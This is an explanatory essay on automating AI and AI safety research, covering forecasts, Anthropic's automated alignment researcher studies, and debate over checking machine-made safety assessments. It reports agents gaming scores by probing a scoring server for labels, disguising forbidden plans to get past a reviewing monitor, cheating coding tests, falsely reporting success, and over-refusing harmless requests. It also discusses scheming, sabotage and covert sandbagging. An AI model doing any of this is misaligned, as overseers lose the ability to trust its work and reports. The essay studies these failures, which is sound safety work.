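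Independent forecasters mostly use stricter definitions. The AI Futures Project regularly forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

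Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a later milestone called AI R&D parity, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined. A company reaches it when dismissing all its AI research and development staff would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be useful after that, but less useful than the AI systems.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
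|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Redwood Research | AI R&D parity | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| April 2026 (as cited by Redwood Research) | Cotra | Similar to AI R&D parity | Median early 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company goal: March 2028 |

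The AI Futures Project's simplest method extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 in mid-2026, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and treated a speed-up of 20 as the level of an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to the spring of 2028. If the speed-up were only 1.2 at the start, as in METR's second trial, the same calculation would give a date a year later. The doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who tend to overestimate the speed-up. This has little effect on the trend if the overestimate stays constant, but if it has grown, the trend is too steep.

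An Automated Coder alone would not automate research. If programming were half the work and the mix of tasks stayed the same, a 20-fold speed-up in coding would make research 1.9 times as fast overall. The forecasts for research therefore also depend on how much invention the rest of the work is assumed to require.

Anthropic argues that most AI progress requires little research judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this work. If they did nearly all of it, people could spend their time choosing directions for many more projects, and progress would keep accelerating even if AI never developed good research judgement.

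Redwood Research accepts that fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up AI progress a lot, because much of it comes from fairly unexciting work. But it points out that most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. Agents do best when they can write their own tests and keep improving a program against them. On some software projects of this kind, they completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. In April, Redwood Research thought AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers at getting results from expensive experiments.

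Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving faster. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The tasks were verifiable, so it is uncertain whether this judgement extends to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

Forecasts shortened again in November, after METR published an assessment based on three months inside Anthropic. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up frontier research dramatically. Earlier in the year, Patel, a podcast host, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months, largely because of AI's progress in fields where results can be verified and what that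 progress implies for AI research.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to the assessment, including those of many sceptics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and considers an AI takeover possible within six to 12 months.

The results on invention don't settle this dispute. The agents' poor performance in InnovationEval is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace the people who devise new training methods. But a forecaster could accept that result and still expect automated AI research by 2028 if they think thousands of small improvements that take few resources to test can achieve as much as new training methods.

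## What AI agents can do in safety research

Safety researchers train and test models much as other AI researchers do, so coding agents are useful to them too, though how useful depends on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments, conceptual research and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, because automating each has different requirements and risks. Safety work can also be divided by how much of it is code.

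| Kind of work | How much of it is code | How people judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Most | Whether the test is hard, fair and relevant |
| Training experiments | Nearly all | Scores on existing tests |
| Studying model internals | The experiments, but not their interpretation | Whether the explanation holds up in further experiments |
| Conceptual work on what to aim for | Almost none | Expert opinion of the arguments |

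### Building tests

A safety test needs scenarios, a program that runs a model through them, and a way to grade the model's behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the open-source tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The tool's grades correlated strongly with human grades, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave.

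With Bloom, a person still decides what to test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) let an agent make that decision too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to design a benchmark of ten tasks and revise it over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted it and criticism from an AI judge. The judge was necessary because an agent that only tries to make other models fail can write impossible tasks. These benchmarks measured research skills, not safety, but designing a safety test involves the same decisions.

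The agent completed the whole process alone, but the benchmark it built was far too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. That score is only a rough guide to how easy such benchmarks are, because there was one fully autonomous run and the agent chose its own topic. Human direction helped most when it was detailed, which led to harder benchmarks. On a benchmark about judging whether an author's reply resolved a peer reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence instruction and 65.9 on the version built from a full specification with sources chosen by a person. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

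The judge found errors in some drafts. In one, the files given to the models contained hints about the answers. Another cited a chapter of a statistics book, but the file the agent had saved was the home page of a university department.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Once a good test exists, an agent can run training experiments to improve a model's score on it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that generates training examples for a known safety failure and fine-tunes the model on them. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak. It follows a fixed procedure, but in two later studies Anthropic gave its agents much more freedom and called them automated alignment researchers.

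The April study examined weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task, and they will make mistakes when judging the systems' work. Researchers simulate this by using a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. If the student copies the teacher's mistakes, it gains nothing from being larger. Ideally, it uses the labels as hints about the task and relies on its own knowledge for the rest.

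The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "achieved" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4 per cent.

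Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This closed about 96 per cent of the gap between the researchers' score and a PGR of 1.

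The agents' work cost about $18,000, including computation, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a combined 112 hours on the problem. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers in its August study, their time would have cost about $17,000. The agents achieved much more for roughly the same money. But the researchers had only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting methods to that test.

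Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. They did best with little guidance. Each started from a different but vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow made the results worse because it pushed agents to run full experiments before testing ideas on a small scale.

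One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on how confident the teacher was and whether the student gives the same label before any training. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses the trained student to correct them again.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which none of the researchers had predicted. In a mathematics task, the student had to judge whether answers were correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In a programming task, agents ran the code against tests instead of having the student judge it.

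Some agents used the scoring server to find the correct labels. An agent would change its prediction for one example, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the score rose. Since there were only two possible labels, this revealed the right one. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company disqualified the entries it caught.

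### Whether the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming, because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor for code.

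Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported how the best method performs in production. The researchers suspect the method failed because they used too simple a way of asking the model for its opinion. On the production data, the model's preferences between two answers were too weak to correct any labels. They also concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

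### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents the more practical job of training models to stop misbehaving in ten ways: sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

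Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from an open model that had 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Each agent read a survey of published methods, chose an approach, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and received its scores. Agents could not use test data or imitate the answers of a stronger model, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

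The agents optimised performance on three to five public benchmarks per failure. The safety gap on each benchmark was the distance from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, and the score was the share of that gap that the training closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved got zero. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure.

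To check that these gains were real, the researchers tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. Selected methods also produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Finally, the researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure.

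Methods that did well on the benchmarks did not always improve Petri ratings as much. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, 86 per cent of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, it lowered the rating from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28 per cent of the way, although the agents had closed more than 80 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well in Petri, at 5.4. The last gains on the benchmarks may therefore have mattered little, though Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined only four methods for each of two failures.

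Having several benchmarks was essential. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71 per cent of its gap. The same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 12 per cent.

### What the fixes cost the models

The researchers tested whether the fixes made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the full report shows that instruction-following scores fell with the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Knowledge scores held up in most cases.

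These methods passed the check because it used only 200 to 300 questions per test and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten drops in instruction-following could be noise, but all ten are unlikely to be. A retitled version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

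Models can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best model to pass all the checks scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 models that failed the checks, 69 failed the one on refusing harmless requests. The agents could reduce many kinds of harmful behaviour together, but large safety gains usually made the model less helpful.

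### Comparison with researchers and with Anthropic's own training

For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote down training ideas, with up to eight hours for each. They averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the study's team implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

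The most striking result was for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 per cent. But this compares the agents' best methods with an average human idea. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20 per cent. Both took the same basic approach of training the model to answer a question under pressure as it would answer the plain question. The agents also tried about 150 methods and saw the score of each one, whereas the researchers couldn't see results or revise their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods and people would refine them.

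In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents in 30 runs without one. Most of the agents' methods were improvements on published ones. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This fits the pattern in capability research, where agents are much better at tuning and combining known methods than at inventing new ones.

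Anthropic also compared an agent's work with the company's own training procedure. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to fix ten failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap as measured by the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours the agent, which had only ten failures to fix and was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. The study did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

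Cheating was less of a problem than in April, perhaps partly because agents now had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not work out the labels one at a time. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

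### Studying model internals

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal calculations do. Agents can run the experiments and, increasingly, interpret the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the agent receives one component of a model, some example texts and a few initial measurements. After every new result, it is instructed to suggest two to five explanations that fit and then test them, for instance by switching the component off and checking whether the model's output changes.

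*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that carries out a whole interpretability project. Separate agents propose a hypothesis, test it with a library of 32 methods, check the conclusions and decide what to revise. GPT-5.4 serves as an independent reviewer.

Agents tend to fail at checking their hypotheses. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents received a circuit, a small group of components known to produce a certain behaviour, and had to name each component's role and explain what the circuit does. Many of the explanations were useful, and the stronger models usually started from hypotheses that fitted the evidence. Most failures came when the agents had to validate their hypotheses. For famous circuits, a correct explanation is weak evidence of skill, because the agent may remember it from a published paper.

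It is also unclear how much agents gain from examining a model's internals. Researchers have given them activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity in plain language. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools of this sort bring agents no clear benefit. Agents can also investigate a model just by testing its behaviour.

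### Conceptual work

Some safety research involves almost no code. Researchers ask, for example, what a well-aligned system should do when its instructions conflict with its users' interests, or which future risks deserve attention now. Experiments can't settle these questions, so progress depends on good arguments.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measured some of the skills involved in safety research. The largest part of the index tests whether a model rates 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk as an expert would. Another part checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model makes a mistake if it rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone, whatever A and B are. The last part has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself.

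Random guessing scores 0. Because experts don't fully agree with each other, even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the arguments. With weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the highest realistic score is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the best result in August, at 73.6. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the decision theory questions right, so models have nearly solved those, but they still score well below the ceiling on arguments. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the argument test to start to become too easy in about a year.

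The index covers only part of conceptual research. It measures how well models judge arguments but not yet whether they can come up with good ones, and a high score doesn't show that a model can find questions worth asking. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with one researcher, although other experts' ratings were fairly similar.

### Why the successes came on problems with a score

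Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually well suited to automation. With a reliable score, an agent can discard its failures and keep the few ideas that work, as the Stanford search did. Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas this way may make up for a lack of research taste. Without a reliable score, an expert has to evaluate every idea, and the agent gets little feedback to help it improve.

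A fair amount of safety research has a score or could be given one. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists resistance to jailbreaks, training small models, and games in which an agent must find a behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model. People still have to decide which scores matter, and some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

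Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Testing each fix would take many long runs, so an agent could try far fewer ideas.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, agents are taking over the work that is becoming less of a bottleneck. Meta's experiment suggests that agents still need detailed human direction to build a demanding test, and the results on prompt injection show how badly a fix can fail when agents optimise it against a poor test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that errors could go unnoticed where no trustworthy score exists.

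Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will help with research that is hard to score. If people could train a strong model well with imperfect labels, they might be able to train agents to judge such research. The method would have to work on many kinds of task, and the agents' best one recovered less than half the gap on programming.

### Obstacles for smaller teams

Many small teams can afford to run agents. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not including the chips for training. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, used even fewer resources. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol one GPU and 12 hours to restore safe behaviour in a 12-billion-parameter model whose refusals had been removed.

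Work on larger models is much more expensive. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, each of the 12 agents had eight H100 chips, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours. Outside teams also can't repeat the experiment on Opus 4.8, because they have no access to Anthropic's unfinished models.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder safety research, since researchers often have to work with harmful requests. Skye and Eam left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering the safeguards. Fable 5 refused some of the questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so Cooper and colleagues had to use Opus 5's answers instead.

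Another obstacle is specialised software. Public code contains many examples of the standard tools for training models but far fewer of the packages for interpretability and safety testing. In 2025, coding agents made mostly small mistakes with the standard tools but often misunderstood how the specialised packages worked. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Safety researchers have proposed simple remedies, such as putting a package's whole code into one file that the agent can read, or having agents write guides based on their errors. Teams could also share ready-made workspaces in which the agent can change the method but not the program that scores it. This would save each team setup work and prevent accidental changes to the test.

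Some of the necessary tools are already free. Anthropic has released Petri, Bloom and A3, as well as AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that teams can use to practise finding problems. The code for both studies of automated alignment researchers is also public, so a small team can start with working agents and tests and spend its time choosing what to measure.

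## Whether machine-made safety research can be checked

Before a company releases a new model, someone has to decide whether it is safe. No benchmark can settle this, so the decision rests on many experiments and a judgement about what they mean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that if AI agents do most of this work, the conclusion could be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper is by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

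### From test results to a safety assessment

One plan for automating safety research works in steps. Researchers first confirm that a starting agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This agent then helps them study a slightly more capable one. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. People do a smaller share of the work at each step, until the process reaches systems far more capable than any person.

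The argument starts from the premise that such an assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated. If a developer assigns a 1 per cent risk to each of many agents, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. A falsely low estimate is worse than no estimate because the developer will act on it.

Producing the number involves fuzzy tasks, some of which are much harder to supervise than others. People can reliably judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write an exact rule for it. But research judgements can stay wrong for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether.

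Safety measurements are particularly hard to interpret because researchers can't give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it takes it. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how well the result predicts behaviour after release. In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks and audits as only proxies for how a deployed model might misbehave. Someone must also combine all the findings into one estimate, which is hard when the findings depend on each other.

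Most fields correct their errors over time, as physicists did when new experiments and a better theory led them to give up the ether. Safety researchers may not get the chance, since an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to make these assessments well the first time.

### Errors that reviewers miss

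There are reasons to expect agents' research mistakes to be harder to find than people's. One is that developers train agents on human approval. Suppose agents submit 100 flawed papers, half with obvious errors and half with subtle ones. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, 50 flawed papers get through, and 45 of them contain subtle errors. Training that rewards approval then makes papers with subtle errors more common. Human researchers also want approval, but reviews don't directly modify their brains the way training modifies a model.

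Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name containing "scheming test", which the model being tested can see. Language models can also pick up clues about a text's author that people miss, so a model could recognize a test from signs no reviewer would check. Later research might rely on concepts that people cannot understand at all, and its volume would pressure reviewers to read quickly.

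People devised the score that Anthropic's agents optimised in the weak-to-strong study. If an agent devises the score instead and it has a hidden flaw, every later method that scores well may inherit that flaw.

Tests of current models partly support these worries. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour is mostly easy to catch. The exaggerations in the write-ups from Epoch AI's test of invention were harder to detect, but the experts in the shadow evaluations easily rejected two weak papers by agents. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss errors in agents' safety research more often than in research by humans.

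### Why ten studies can be worth little more than five

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten studies test for this and all clear it. Each study always clears an agent that isn't scheming, but it also clears a scheming agent half the time.

If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming agent is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is

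(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.00024,

which is about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how a scheming agent would behave. There is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case every study misses. If it is right, each study misses a scheming agent four times in nine, independently of the others. Taken alone, each study is exactly as good as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But the chance that all ten miss is now

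0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1003,

and the remaining risk is 1 in 41, a hundred times as high.

| Studies that clear the agent | Risk if errors are independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 1 in 129 | 1 in 36 |
| 10 | 1 in 4,097 | 1 in 41 |
| 20 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 41 |

Because the studies share an assumption, ten more of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Adding one study that didn't depend on the assumption would halve the risk to about 1 in 81, even if that study were only as good as the others at detecting scheming.

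The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all rely on one theory of what drives agents' behaviour. Studies can share errors because the agents have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers have the same biases, or everyone uses the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others can involve a whole group of papers even when no two are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs would not reveal them. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, all the studies that had assumed this was impossible would fail together.

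Experiments so far suggest that AI agents tend to come up with similar ideas. Without outside direction, the copies of Claude in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did so, as did models from different companies in Prime Intellect's optimizer trials. Using another company's model as a reviewer may therefore remove fewer shared errors than one would hope.

A reader of the forum summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that people will trust all research by AI agents less, because they will know that some of it is bad but not which parts. Millions of papers by agents might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main problem is lost productivity, and miscalibration is a smaller one.

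People will probably be more sceptical of machine-made studies, but a fixed discount would not correct for shared errors. In the example, counting the ten studies as three gives a risk of 1 in 33, which happens to be close to the true risk of 1 in 41. With 20 studies, the same discount leaves six and gives 1 in 257, although the true risk has not changed. The discount would have to grow with the number of studies, and nobody could set it correctly without knowing what the studies share.

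Another reader compares the problem to the pricing of complex loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their models worked until prices fell, then all failed at once.

### Remedies and how far they have come

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for judgements that people can't check well. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill generalises. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then be good at designing new ones. But if nobody can tell a good new honesty test from a bad one, nobody can measure how much of the skill carried over. Researchers would need either a theory of generalisation that reliably predicts this or a better way of judging the new tests.

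The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides until their disagreement narrows to a point a person can decide. These methods help only if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but some of these remain matters of opinion among experts, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. The existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to combine. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other, which no current method does satisfactorily.

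Developers could select and train reviewers better, or have experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing each other's reasons. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to help but not to be enough. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but these work only for dependencies that somebody has noticed.

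Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new results. These would be scored by how well a second agent, shown only those results, could predict the original papers' conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer findings to combine. But if the original papers shared an error, a faithful summary would preserve it. To find out which errors escape review, one team could have an agent hide mistakes in a set of papers, and another team could use agents to help search for them. Both ideas are still proposals, and the institute's team reports minimal progress so far on training agents for such tasks.

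### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a lower target in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The agents need only match the best human experts at safety research, and people can keep checking their work. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of reaching this target, largely because people can evaluate research in more than one way.

A reader can check a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, which evaluates the output, or by looking at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which evaluates the process. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but also because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence, which could invent one more easily.

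Reviewers usually have good evidence about the process behind a human colleague's work, since they know that the colleague is trying to do it well. They have less such evidence about an AI agent. Researchers could gather more by, for instance, training an agent on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard to check. They could also study what happens inside the model.

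How well people can evaluate machine-made research depends on the kind of research. Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest to evaluate. In experimental science, people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can keep correcting those judgments with new data and mathematics, and such fields have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can't correct their judgments this way when they need to, and experts often go on disagreeing. Even a great conceptual advance can be checked if it makes testable predictions, as astronomers showed with Einstein's theory of relativity.

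Carlsmith counts much of today's safety research as experimental science done under unusually good conditions. Unlike biologists studying a brain, researchers can inspect and change any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. The experiments also often need less computation than capability research does.

The plan is therefore to automate experimental safety research first and use it to find better ways to check everything else. Agents could run thousands of experiments on scalable oversight. In one, developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields would try to reach the same results with the model's help. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

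Carlsmith also describes many ways this could fail. Safety research is a young field with few experts and few examples to train on, and the experts disagree about which existing work is good. Breaking a problem into parts may not help enough, just as a large team of untrained people probably could not evaluate new work in string theory piece by piece. Companies might also have too little time before AI becomes dangerous, or devote too little computation and staff to the work.

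### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts agree about most of the facts. Both see the weak point as judgement that experiments cannot test, and both recommend testing oversight methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert but hard for others to judge, or finished research that a model has not seen, and Carlsmith's string theory experiment does both.

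They differ more about the last step, reaching an overall judgment from the evidence. Carlsmith accepts that this step is partly conceptual, since it means combining many findings, but is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances at the level of human experts. In the worked example, combining the findings produced an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a hundred, even though every study reported its own error rate correctly.

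In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith points out that engineers already reach such judgments about rockets and nuclear plants without philosophy, because they understand the technology well enough to extend their knowledge to a case where failure is unacceptable. This is a good reply for an agent that closely resembles ones already studied, but it is weaker for a more capable successor, particularly one that can tell when it is being tested.

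One reader who replied to the institute's summary, a specialist in verifying robots and other physical AI systems, thinks engineering methods could shrink the problem. Testers can list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered, so this part of the checking need not depend on one overall judgement. The hardest part would then be behaviour that changes because it is being measured. Another reader gives a counterexample from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. The engineers had checked the right things against the wrong standard, and specialists in human behaviour had to point this out.

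Carlsmith is also reassured that companies face evaluation problems across many fields. They want AI to do biology and plan business strategies, so they will invest in ways of judging such work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this commercial progress will carry over to safety research. Models have become good at writing, for example, because people can tell good writing from bad, which gives developers a reliable training signal. A commenter on the forum copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that a company can eventually check its capability research against revenue, but can check alignment only through fallible human judgement. Carlsmith concedes that mistakes in safety research could do much more harm and that solutions from other fields might come too late.

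Carlsmith's argument is stronger for the next few generations of agents, whose experiments people can repeat and understand. But when a developer wants to rely on a very large body of agreeing results, the institute's argument is stronger, because agreement between similar agents is weak evidence even across many results.

### Deliberate sabotage

Both accounts so far assume the agents are not scheming. A scheming agent could produce flawed research on purpose, and a review process that catches honest mistakes may not catch deliberate ones. Carlsmith compares reviewing such research to checking the code of an employee who wants the company to fail. The agent could also withhold good ideas, and reviewers can't see what is missing from a paper. According to the news publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it probably could not catch the model covertly underperforming.

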